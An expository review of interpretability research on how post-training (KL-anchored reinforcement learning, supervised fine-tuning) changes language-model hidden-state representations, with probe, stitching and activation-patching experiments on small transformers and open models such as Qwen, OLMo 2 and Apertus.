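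Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences of this kind and recovered the belief states from the hidden states by linear regression. Even belief states that give the same next-token prediction had different representations. In a process with many such belief states, the distances between representations followed the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

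Two beliefs about the nuisance variable can give the same prediction for the next token and still differ. Suppose one observer thinks that $f$ has its first or second value with equal probability, and another is sure that it has its third. Both give each nuisance symbol a 50% chance. If the first symbol appears, the first observer expects it again with probability 0.81, while the second observer still expects it with probability 0.5.

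At occasional query markers, the model chooses one of the six tokens. It earns a reward of 1 if the token's task symbol matches $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the two tokens that share a task symbol earn the same reward. The expected reward therefore depends only on the probabilities of the three values of $c$. Li and colleagues call the set of differences between beliefs that leave these probabilities unchanged the *reward-null kernel*. A belief over nine states has eight free dimensions, because its entries sum to 1. The reward depends on two of them, and the other six form the kernel. Three of the six affect the prediction of the next token (the visible part), and the other three affect only the predictions of later tokens (the invisible part).

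The main networks were transformers with four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. Pretraining brought them within 0.0005 nats of the lowest possible loss, so they had learned nearly everything useful for predicting the sequences. Li and colleagues then post-trained them for 5,000 steps with various objectives. Before each batch of runs, the researchers recorded their predictions and their criteria for each outcome.

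### Three measurements: R, U and A

They measured three things, each as a ratio to its value in the base model, so that 1 means no change.

- *R* is decodability. A refitted linear probe predicts the belief's coordinates in the kernel, and its score on new sequences is the $R^2$. The probes use whitened hidden states and no penalty. $R_{\text{vis}}$ and $R_{\text{inv}}$ give the results for the two parts of the kernel.
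- *U* is use. Each test pairs two sequences with the same task symbols and different nuisance symbols. The correct probabilities for $c$ are the same in both, so any difference in the model's decision must come from the nuisance. $U$ is the average size of that difference, in log-probabilities, over 4,096 pairs.
- *A* is allocation, the share of the hidden states' variance that the kernel accounts for.

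Measuring $U$ requires changing the input and comparing the decisions, without a probe, so $U$ doesn't count information that is readable but that the model doesn't use. However, it covers the whole kernel at once. In the base model the decision is the next-token distribution, which the invisible part cannot affect, so in practice a fall in $U$ shows that the model has stopped responding to the visible part.

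The combination of the three identifies what happened to the information. A frozen probe supplies one more clue:

| What happened | R | U | A | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Falls | Falls if the decision used it | Usually falls | Fails |
| Rerouted | Near 1 | Falls | Any value | Works or fails |
| Rescaled | Near 1 | Near 1 | Falls | Works or fails |
| Rotated, with later layers compensating | 1 | 1 | 1 | Works or fails, depending on the angle |
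| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | Works |

A pure rotation that the later layers undo therefore leaves $R$, $U$ and $A$ unchanged. Only a frozen probe or a direct comparison of directions can distinguish it from no change. If the later layers don't undo the rotation, the information stays readable at the same variance but the decision responds to the wrong directions, which can look like rerouting.

Rescaling is an alternative to the rotation form of the reparameterisation hypothesis, but the affine form includes it, because a stretch that the later layers undo is an invertible change of coordinates. Li and colleagues proved that such a stretch can give the hidden states almost any covariance without affecting information or behaviour. Since $A$ is a share, it can fall without the information shrinking if everything else grows.

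### Why a KL penalty protects some distinctions

The reference anchor, the penalty that keeps a trained model near its starting point, turns out to have an exact consequence for information that the reward ignores. Fix a sequence of tokens so far. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the trained model chooses token $a$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ the starting model's probability, and $q(a)$ the expected reward. Training maximises

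$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Now define a new distribution, with $Z$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}.$$

Substituting it into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes's rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

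The *anchor identity* follows by taking the log-odds of two tokens, in which $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(a')} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a')} + \frac{q(a)-q(a')}{\beta}.$$

If two tokens have the same expected reward, the last term is zero, and the optimum keeps the starting model's log-odds between them however weak the penalty is. Suppose the starting model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 goes to tokens with zero reward. With a reward of 1 for each correct token and $\beta = 0.5$, their probabilities rise to 0.62 and 0.21, and the odds between them are still 3 to 1. With no penalty, every way of dividing the probability between the two correct tokens is equally good.

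GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) had already published this part of the result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and had shown that it also holds when the KL divergence is reversed. They see this as a problem, because a correct answer that the starting model rarely gives stays rare relative to a common one. Li and colleagues add a comparison between sequences. If two sequences lead to beliefs that differ only within the reward-null kernel, each token has the same expected reward after either sequence, so the last term cancels when we subtract one sequence's log-odds from the other's. Any log-odds therefore differs between the two sequences by the same amount in the optimum as in the starting model.

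In the artificial world, how the starting model splits probability between two equally rewarded tokens depends on what it infers about $f$. A policy that reproduces this split has to keep responding to $f$, although the reward never depends on it. This requirement protects only the visible part of the kernel, because the invisible part doesn't affect the starting model's choice of token.

Supervised fine-tuning offers no such protection. If the training labels come from a demonstrator who knows $c$ and always names the same token for a given value of $c$, the best policy is a mixture of the demonstrator's choices, weighted by the probabilities of $c$, and need not depend on $f$.

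### Results by training objective

Trained networks could have fallen short of these optima, since the identity describes only the endpoint of perfect training. In the main world they mostly came close:

| Training | R, visible | R, invisible | U | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.37–0.41 |
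| Reinforcement learning or DPO, β = 0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |

Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed token for each value of $c$ produced the clearest rerouting. The visible part kept an $R$ of 0.98, while $U$ fell to 0.15. The network as a whole still used the information, since its next-token predictions responded to the nuisance at 0.56 of their original strength.

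The model could learn the task without this rerouting. Reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ reached almost the same average reward as supervised fine-tuning (0.691 against 0.693) with $U$ still at 1.00. Supervised fine-tuning caused the rerouting because the author of the labels chose between equally good tokens, whereas under the anchor the model's own preferences determined the choice.

With a weaker penalty, $U$ fell as low as 0.78, although the identity implies that it should stay at 1. A second measure suggests that this drop matters little. Li and colleagues plotted the trained model's log-odds between equally rewarded tokens against the starting model's and found a slope between 0.93 and 1.02 wherever $\beta$ was at least 0.04. They calculated this slope only for the value of $c$ to which the policy assigned the highest probability. Most of the loss in $U$ probably came from tokens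 to which the policy assigned almost no probability, since training on sampled choices does little to correct their relative odds.

Without an anchor, policies tended to settle on one token for each value of $c$, whatever the nuisance. The corresponding $U$ of 0.53 to 0.67 understates this, because $U$ measures changes in log-probabilities. For example, if the starting model's log-odds for a pair of sequences are 2 and $-2$, it chooses the first token with probability 0.88 in one case and 0.12 in the other. GRPO without an anchor did roughly the equivalent of halving these log-odds and adding 5, which gives probabilities of 0.998 and 0.98. The gap between the log-odds is still half its original size, but the model now chooses the first token almost every time in both cases.

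In the main world, the collapse happened in all 48 additional runs, which combined three pretrained models, eight random seeds and two versions of the training algorithm. In two other artificial worlds, the outcome depended on the pretrained model, and some policies became more sensitive to the nuisance instead of less. So the reward alone doesn't determine what an unanchored model does with information it no longer needs. It is safer to say that the anchor preserves the starting model's use of such information than that its absence causes rerouting.

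At the same KL divergence from the starting model, anchored models kept more of its preferences between tied tokens than unanchored models did, so they did not behave differently only because they had moved less. The invisible part was about equally decodable in both (0.82 to 0.94 with an anchor and 0.86 to 0.87 without). The anchor affected how the models used the information, while the distance they had moved was a better guide to how much remained decodable.

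### Variance that vanished while information stayed

$A$ fell in nearly every run, whether or not the model kept or used the information. Across all the experiments, 172 runs reduced the kernel's share of the variance to less than a tenth of its original value. In 153 of these (89%), $R$ stayed at 0.9 or higher, so it would have been wrong to infer information loss from the shrinking variance. That rate depends on the mix of objectives Li and colleagues chose, so it shouldn't be applied to other models.

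The anchor identity explains some of the shrinkage. At the optimum, the log-odds between tokens with different rewards grow in proportion to $1/\beta$, while those between equally rewarded tokens don't change. The kernel's share of the variance in the output log-probabilities therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.003 at $\beta = 0.04$, even though its contribution hasn't changed.

### A change of coordinates under the anchor

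The same experiments provide some of the best evidence for reparameterisation. With $\beta = 0.04$, the subspace of the residual stream that carries the kernel rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe fitted to the base model and then frozen failed on the trained model, but a refitted probe could still recover the information intact.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the decision depended on the information in its new location. They took two sequences that differ only in the nuisance, overwrote part of one hidden state with the corresponding part of the other, and measured how much of the difference in the decisions transferred. Overwriting the kernel's original subspace transferred 78% to 88% of the difference, compared with 94% to 97% for the refitted subspace.

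Duan's repaired probes showed that information can survive in a new direction, but not that the model still acted on it. Here $U$ also stayed high, and the true belief states are known, so the refitted probe can't have picked up a convenient cue such as vocabulary. In the same runs, $A$ fell to between 0.13 and 0.18, which rules out a pure rotation; the change was closer to a rotation combined with a stretch. The original subspace still carried most of the effect, which suggests that the largest angles belonged to directions that mattered little to the decision. Li and colleagues measured only the subspace that carries the kernel, so their result doesn't show that one map fits the whole hidden state.

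### What it took to erase information

Ordinary post-training weakened the invisible part of the kernel but did not remove it. Most of the weakening happened in the first 300 steps, after which it stopped or slowed. To find out what would complete the erasure, Li and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps with a very strong weight decay of 1, which gradually shrinks weights that no part of the objective supports.

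| Training with strong weight decay | R, visible | R, invisible | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Under supervised fine-tuning, the invisible part's $R$ was 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. The anchored model, given the same treatment, kept nearly all of the visible part, which it needed to reproduce the starting model's preferences. Each of these long runs used a single random seed.

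Experiments with GRUs, recurrent networks that carry one running state from token to token, support the idea that information survives when the network needs it. A transformer can recompute the nuisance from earlier tokens at each query, but a GRU has only its running state, so under an anchor it must carry the full belief about $f$ for the next query. Under the same weight decay, anchored GRUs kept the invisible part whole, with an $R$ of 0.99 to 1.02, compared with 0.64 in the transformer. After supervised fine-tuning without strong decay, GRUs stopped using the invisible part in their own calculations. When Li and colleagues swapped it between sequences, later predictions responded at about 0.01 of the base model's strength, although more than half of the information was still decodable.

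The decay in this stress test is far from normal practice. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam that multiplies each weight at each step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay. At their standard learning rate of 0.00003, a weight with no gradient would shrink to about 22% of its size in 50,000 steps. At the learning rate of 0.000001 they used for language models, 1,000 steps with the same decay would shrink it by only 0.1%. Weight decay is therefore an unlikely cause of erasure in a short reinforcement learning run.

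Sustained pressure isn't the only possible cause of lost readability, however. The readability that Dingeto added to Pythia with an extra objective soon faded under ordinary next-token training. In Li and colleagues' networks, by contrast, pretraining had encouraged the network to represent the nuisance, so their claim that erasure requires sustained pressure may hold only for information that pretraining has favoured in this way.

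### What a small share of the variance costs

Information may be hard to use in further training even if a refitted probe can still decode it. Li and colleagues froze each post-trained network and trained a new linear readout for a task that depends on the nuisance variable.

| Network | Steps to reach 95% of the attainable reward |
|---|---|
| Base model | 154–244 |
| After anchored training | 233–432 |
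| After reinforcement learning without an anchor | 943–1,932, or more than 2,000 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | More than 2,000 |

The new readout needed more steps to learn when the network had kept less nuisance variance, with a rank correlation of $-0.93$ between variance and steps. In a network where that variance had dropped two-hundredfold, a probe still decoded the nuisance with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but the new readout learned no faster than one trained on a network that had never seen the sequences.

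Plain gradient descent on a squared error learns slowly along directions in which the hidden states vary little. If the hidden states have variance $\lambda$ along a direction and the learning rate is $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining error along it by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the error falls to 5% of its initial value in about 300 steps. With $\lambda = 1/200$ and the same learning rate, this takes about 60,000 steps. A least-squares probe avoids this slowdown because it solves for its weights directly. Whitening the hidden states, or using an optimiser that adapts its step to each direction, would reduce the slowdown.

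A related experiment suggests that later training also favours high-variance features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained new classifiers on hidden states containing an easy feature with high variance and a hard one with low variance. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A model can therefore fully retain a rescaled distinction but rely mostly on other features after further fine-tuning.

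### Rescaling in larger networks

If post-training often rescales information, then many published measurements of language models are ambiguous. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank across training stages. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal axis, the effective rank is

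$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which equals 4 when four axes share the variance equally. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised it, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered it. It's tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning discards information, but a stretch of the hidden states would lower the effective rank just as well.

Their own experiments show that a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at 97.0% when they removed the 50 directions of greatest variance, but fell to 30.8% when they kept only those 50. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in a small network that had learned two features perfectly. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, although both had the same role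 in the output.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that supervised fine-tuning moves and reorients the geometry associated with a model's behaviour, while reward-based training mostly keeps that geometry and changes how strongly the output responds to it. The result for reward-based training fits the high CKA that Chan and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. But neither study established which distinctions the new objective had made irrelevant, so neither can show whether a given change was erasure, rerouting or rescaling.

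Evidence from weights seems at first to count against rescaling. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) examined 12 chains of post-trained language models. They expressed each change to a weight matrix in terms of the original matrix's singular directions, the pairs of input and output directions that it connects. This separated changes in the strength of the connections from changes in which directions are connected. The strengths hardly changed, and the cosine between the old and new lists of singular values always exceeded 0.9999. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved maths scores, removing the changes in strength left the model within 4.3 points of its post-trained score. The exception was DeepSeek's distillation into a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which lost 20.3 points.

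But these results concern the weights, and hidden states can be rescaled while singular values stay fixed. Suppose a layer amplifies one of two features tenfold and leaves the other unchanged. If the two start with equal variance, the first accounts for 99% of the output's variance. If training then swaps the features' places at the input, the layer's singular values are still 10 and 1, but the first feature's share falls to 1%. Maths scores also don't measure whether a model keeps information that maths doesn't require. Qi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that post-training works by strengthening or weakening existing connections, but their results don't establish what happens to distinctions that the reward ignores.

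### Checks on Qwen models

To test whether their findings carry over to language models, Li and colleagues used a method from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). A language model reads up to 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model it has never encountered, and gradually learns to predict them. Across six open language models and 40 hidden Markov models, linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state in the language models' hidden states with an unrelated one, predictions became much worse, which showed that the models use the belief state.

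Li and colleagues applied this test to the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. The peak $R^2$ for the belief state changed by at most 0.05. For the invisible part it changed by at most 0.06, apart from three larger changes in the smallest model. Effective rank in the later half of the network fell by 12% to 19%, but the invisible part's share of the variance rose by 9% to 40%, so the networks had compressed something other than the invisible part.

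That is a clear example of a spectrum shrinking without a loss of readable information. It is a mild test of what post-training erases, though, because the model works out the belief state from the prompt and Alibaba's post-training presumably had nothing to do with hidden Markov models. The peak is also the best value over all layers, so it could stay the same while individual layers changed. For the invisible part, Li and colleagues used a penalised probe on the leading principal components, which recovers information more easily when it has more variance. The invisible part's variance had risen, so the probe may have made the post-trained models look slightly better than they were.

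A second experiment used GRPO to train two of the base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on the task in the artificial world. The prompt contained the sequence written in six letters, and the models were rewarded only for the correct value of $c$. No run erased any information. With $\beta$ of 0.3 or more, the models' log-odds between equally rewarded letters returned to those of the starting model within 1,000 steps, as the anchor identity predicts.

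Without an anchor, the language models amplified the log-odds ten- to twentyfold and so responded to the nuisance more strongly than before, which is the opposite of what the small transformers had done in the main world. Li and colleagues tried different training lengths and ways of updating the weights, but couldn't explain the difference.

Even with an anchor penalty of 0.04, a strength developers have used in practice, the log-odds first overshot six- to ninefold. In the one longer run, they took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return. A developer who stops after 1,000 steps therefore can't assume that the penalty has preserved the starting model's preferences. Most current recipes for reinforcement learning on checkable answers omit the penalty.

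Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. Only the artificial worlds provide an exact list of what the reward ignores. The task in those worlds is a single choice that doesn't affect what the model sees next, unlike a long chain of reasoning, in which each word changes the context for the rest. All the probes are linear, so they would miss information encoded nonlinearly. The language models all come from one family and have at most 4 billion parameters. Nobody has measured how large these effects are when developers post-train a model on natural tasks.

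## Intact representation, changed readout

After supervised fine-tuning in the artificial worlds, the model could stop acting on information that was still readable. According to a broader account of post-training that starts from such cases, the model still represents its input much as before, and training changes how it computes an answer from that representation.

Changing the readout is almost the reverse of reparameterisation. It changes the model's answers but hardly changes the hidden states it computes for a text, whereas a compensated change of coordinates changes those states and leaves the answers the same.

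### Superficial alignment and the wrapper

The account resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists three kinds of support: developers can adapt a pretrained model with a few training examples, with changes to a few parameters, or with a well-designed prompt. But the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so it's unclear whether these findings have a common cause. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds that the findings show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, not how superficial ordinary alignment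 is.

Evidence for superficial alignment doesn't show whether fine-tuning changes the coordinates of a model's representations. Fine-tuning could preserve all of the model's knowledge and still change the basis in which it is encoded.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks and examined them with probes and by pruning, which removes parts of a network. Fine-tuning typically added a minimal transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of the models' underlying capabilities and rarely altered the capabilities themselves. The wrapper made it look as though the capabilities had changed. Further fine-tuning on a task that needed a wrapped capability revived it within a few gradient steps. They warned that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning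 for something unrelated. They also found supporting evidence in a more realistic setting, using models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports a related result for entity tracking, the ability to follow things mentioned in a text. Fine-tuning on mathematics improved entity tracking by strengthening a mechanism the original model already had.

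### Who wrote this text?

Laubrock tested the changed-readout account on six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each model read a German text and then a question asking whether a human or an AI had written it. The texts were short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock scored each answer by the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human) and converted the AUROC of these scores to $d'$. A negative $d'$ means that human texts tended to get higher AI scores than AI texts.

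| Texts | Probe, median $d'$ | Base models' answers, mean $d'$ | Post-trained models' answers, mean $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| 103 newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| 238 textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), equivalent to a fall in AUROC from about 0.52 to about 0.43. The base models' answers already reflected almost none of the information that a probe could decode, so most of the gap between representation and answer existed before post-training. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes weren't detecting anything subtle.

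The average change remained negative (−0.29) when Laubrock added two other wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus declined with all three. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, so $d'$ describes small differences in preference that rarely changed the answer.

Applying a fixed rule to the wrong kind of text can produce the negative values. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, the probes ranked the chats backwards, with a median $d'$ of about −0.5. Features that mark AI writing in one corpus evidently mark human writing in another. A bias towards answering "human" can't explain the negative values, because it shifts every score equally and so doesn't change their order.

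Most of the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little to it. On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during this stage, and OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50.

Post-training also changed how strongly a sentence stating the share of AI texts in the study affected the models' answers. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by $\ln(0.8/0.2) - \ln(0.2/0.8) = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$ for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models overshot, with rises of 3.67 to 10.93, partly because their log-odds were generally more extreme.

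### Frozen probes at two positions

If post-training changed only the readout, a probe trained on the base model should still work on the post-trained model's activations for the text, but fail where the model forms its answer. Laubrock tested this in both places by training probes on each checkpoint and applying them to the other.

At the text positions, the frozen probes' $d'$ fell by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged across models. At the last prompt position, which produces the answer, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network.

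The small loss at the text positions doesn't show that the text states stayed put, because the frozen probes can't distinguish that from a slight turn. Many of those probes had reached the highest $d'$ that the number of texts allowed, where a moderate loss can go unnoticed. In the chats, which give the most informative test, the largest loss was 0.16, for probes with a $d'$ of 1.30 to 2.48. By the cosine rule for round clouds, turning a direction by 20 degrees would lower such a probe's $d'$ by only 0.08 to 0.15. Laubrock also standardised each checkpoint's states separately, which hides any constant shift.

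In OLMo 2, probes refitted at the last position did as well after post-training as before, so the information there was still readable, but along different directions. In four of the six families, refitted probes did worse on at least one corpus. For Gemma 3 4B, $d'$ fell by 0.52 on the newspaper segments and by 0.90 on the textbook summaries. In these four families, post-training reorganised the answer position and also made some information there harder to read.

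### Stitching two checkpoints together

Probes don't show which part of the network produces the changed answers. Model stitching can narrow this down, because the two checkpoints share an architecture and descend from the same weights. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$.
2. Run the prompt through the embedding and the first $\ell$ layers of one checkpoint.
3. Pass the residual stream, unchanged, to layer $\ell+1$ of the other checkpoint, and let its remaining layers produce the answer.
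4. Measure the hybrid's $d'$. Then swap the two checkpoints' roles and try other values of $\ell$.

Laubrock stitched the base and supervised fine-tuned (SFT) checkpoints of two models and tested them on the textbook summaries.

| Model | Base | SFT | Base layers below SFT layers | SFT layers below base layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (first 8 of 32) | −0.50 (first 8) |
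| OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (first 16 of 32) | −0.48 (first 6) |

The lower layers determined the result. If post-training had changed only the last steps before the answer, the upper layers would have determined it. Describing post-training as a thin wrapper near the output is therefore misleading for this judgement, even if the text representation barely changed.

Some hybrids behaved unlike either parent model. The Apertus hybrid that scored −0.50 did much worse than the SFT model, and replacing only the first layer of the base model raised its $d'$ to 0.73. So stitching identifies weights that can transfer the difference to another network, but not necessarily where the original model computes it. On the chats, the effect of fine-tuning appeared only with the first 16 SFT layers, not with the first 8.

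Stitching also provides evidence about coordinates. If fine-tuning had applied a map $G$ that the later layers undid, the base model's upper layers would have received $Gh$ instead of $h$, and a large rotation would have ruined the hybrid's output. But all the hybrids predicted text fluently, with a perplexity of 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. In these two models, $G$ must therefore be close to the identity along the directions that most affect the later layers.

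### Exchanging hidden states at chosen positions

Stitching swaps the states of the whole prompt at once. Activation patching can swap those of the text alone, or those of the question alone:

1. Run the donor checkpoint on the prompt and save its residual stream after layer $k$ at every position.
2. Run the recipient checkpoint on the same prompt up to layer $k$.
3. Overwrite the recipient's states at the chosen positions with the donor's.
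4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and measure $d'$.

The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

$$\frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

Patching every position at layer $k$ amounts to stitching there, so the two methods aren't independent tests. At layer 16, halfway through both networks, Laubrock found the following for the textbook summaries:

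| Recipient and donor | Recipient alone | With donor's text states | With donor's states after the text | Donor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base, from SFT | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Apertus SFT, from base | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 2 base, from SFT | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 SFT, from base | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

For OLMo 2, the text column gives the range over 12 layers, and the text states didn't transfer the difference at any of them. In Apertus, the text states transferred between 22% and 64% of the difference at various layers up to layer 12, and none from layer 14 onwards. Even the instruction before the text carried part of the difference in the lower layers. So the claim that post-training didn't change the text states fits OLMo 2 well on this judgement, but fits Apertus only from the middle of the network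 upwards.

The model may still use the text even though patching the text states at layer 16 has no effect, because later positions have already received information from the recipient's own text states in lower layers. Patching positions after the text transfers all the information they have accumulated by that layer, so it locates the difference at that depth but doesn't identify the computation that caused it.

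### Post-training that repaired the answers

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock took 748 pairs of true and false negated statements from Marks and Tegmark's public data. Probes at the last position separated true from false perfectly in every base model ($d' = 4.54$, the maximum here), but the answers of several base models did not.

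| Model | Base model's answers, $d'$ | Post-trained model's answers, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False", so their scores are less reliable. For Apertus and OLMo 2, stitching traced the repair mainly to layers 9 to 16. In all four models that needed repair, the repair was in the states after the statement from about the middle of the network onwards.

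The models differed at lower layers. In OLMo 2, inserting only the SFT model's states for the statement at layer 12 raised the base model's $d'$ from 0.34 to 2.59. The SFT model scored 3.09 on the same examples, so the patch transferred 82% of the improvement. The corresponding maximum was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. Placing the statement before the question gave a similar result in OLMo 2 (75% at layer 12). A transformer can't use a later question when it computes the states of an earlier statement, so fine-tuning must have changed how OLMo 2 represents negation in general.

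That case fits neither account. The text representation changed, contrary to the changed-readout account. But the base model's upper layers could use the new states without any map, so the change wasn't mainly one of coordinates. Fine-tuning seems to have put better information into a form that those layers could already use.

Another result, for negated statements, is hard to reconcile with a single affine map at the last position. Laubrock trained probes on affirmative statements and applied them to negated ones from the same checkpoint. In the base models, the probes ordered the negated statements backwards ($d'$ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus), probably because they detected whether the city and country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained in the same way ordered them correctly (0.69 and 3.05). If fine-tuning had only applied an affine map, each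 old probe would have a counterpart that gives every statement the same score as before, so the order should have stayed backwards. The result doesn't strictly rule out such a map, because many probes can separate the affirmative statements almost perfectly, and a penalised fit may choose a different one after a change of coordinates.

### Two thousand labelled examples

Training data may explain why post-training helped one judgement and harmed the other. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and Laubrock found none that asked whether a human or an AI had written a text. To test the effect of such examples, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some runs added 1,994 authorship judgements of German news texts. Their labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that AI writing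 is formal.

| Test texts | No judgements added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook texts but made them worse than chance on the chats, most likely because the model had learned to rely on features that identify AI news. Laubrock trained a probe on the untouched base model's representations of news and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for models trained on random labels. Two classifiers based on word and character sequences in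 the same news matched the correct-label models' answers less well (0.32 and 0.43). Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected the answer to information that the base model already represented.

The probe results make this easy to mistake for reparameterisation. At the text positions, frozen probes lost at most 0.02 in $d'$, apart from one loss of 0.15. At the last position, after training with correct labels, they lost 2.09 on the newspaper segments, although refitted probes did about as well as on the base model. The answers to the same texts had improved from near chance to a $d'$ of 2.18, so the later layers hadn't simply undone a change of coordinates, even though reparameterisation also predicts that frozen probes will fail where refitted ones succeed. Even training with random labels lowered the frozen probes' $d'$ by 0.86 at the last position, while barely changing the answers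 on these texts.

The study shows that a small amount of training can determine how a model uses information it already has. It doesn't show that the developers' own fine-tuning damaged the authorship answers in this way. The runs without added judgements left those answers close to the base model's and didn't reproduce the decline seen in the official SFT checkpoint.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

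If fine-tuning stops a model from using some information, the model's representation of that information could still decay later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long this takes in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They generated 16-token sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels. A symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, each of which expands into another pair, and so on down to the tokens. Every symbol has $m$ interchangeable expansions, or synonyms.

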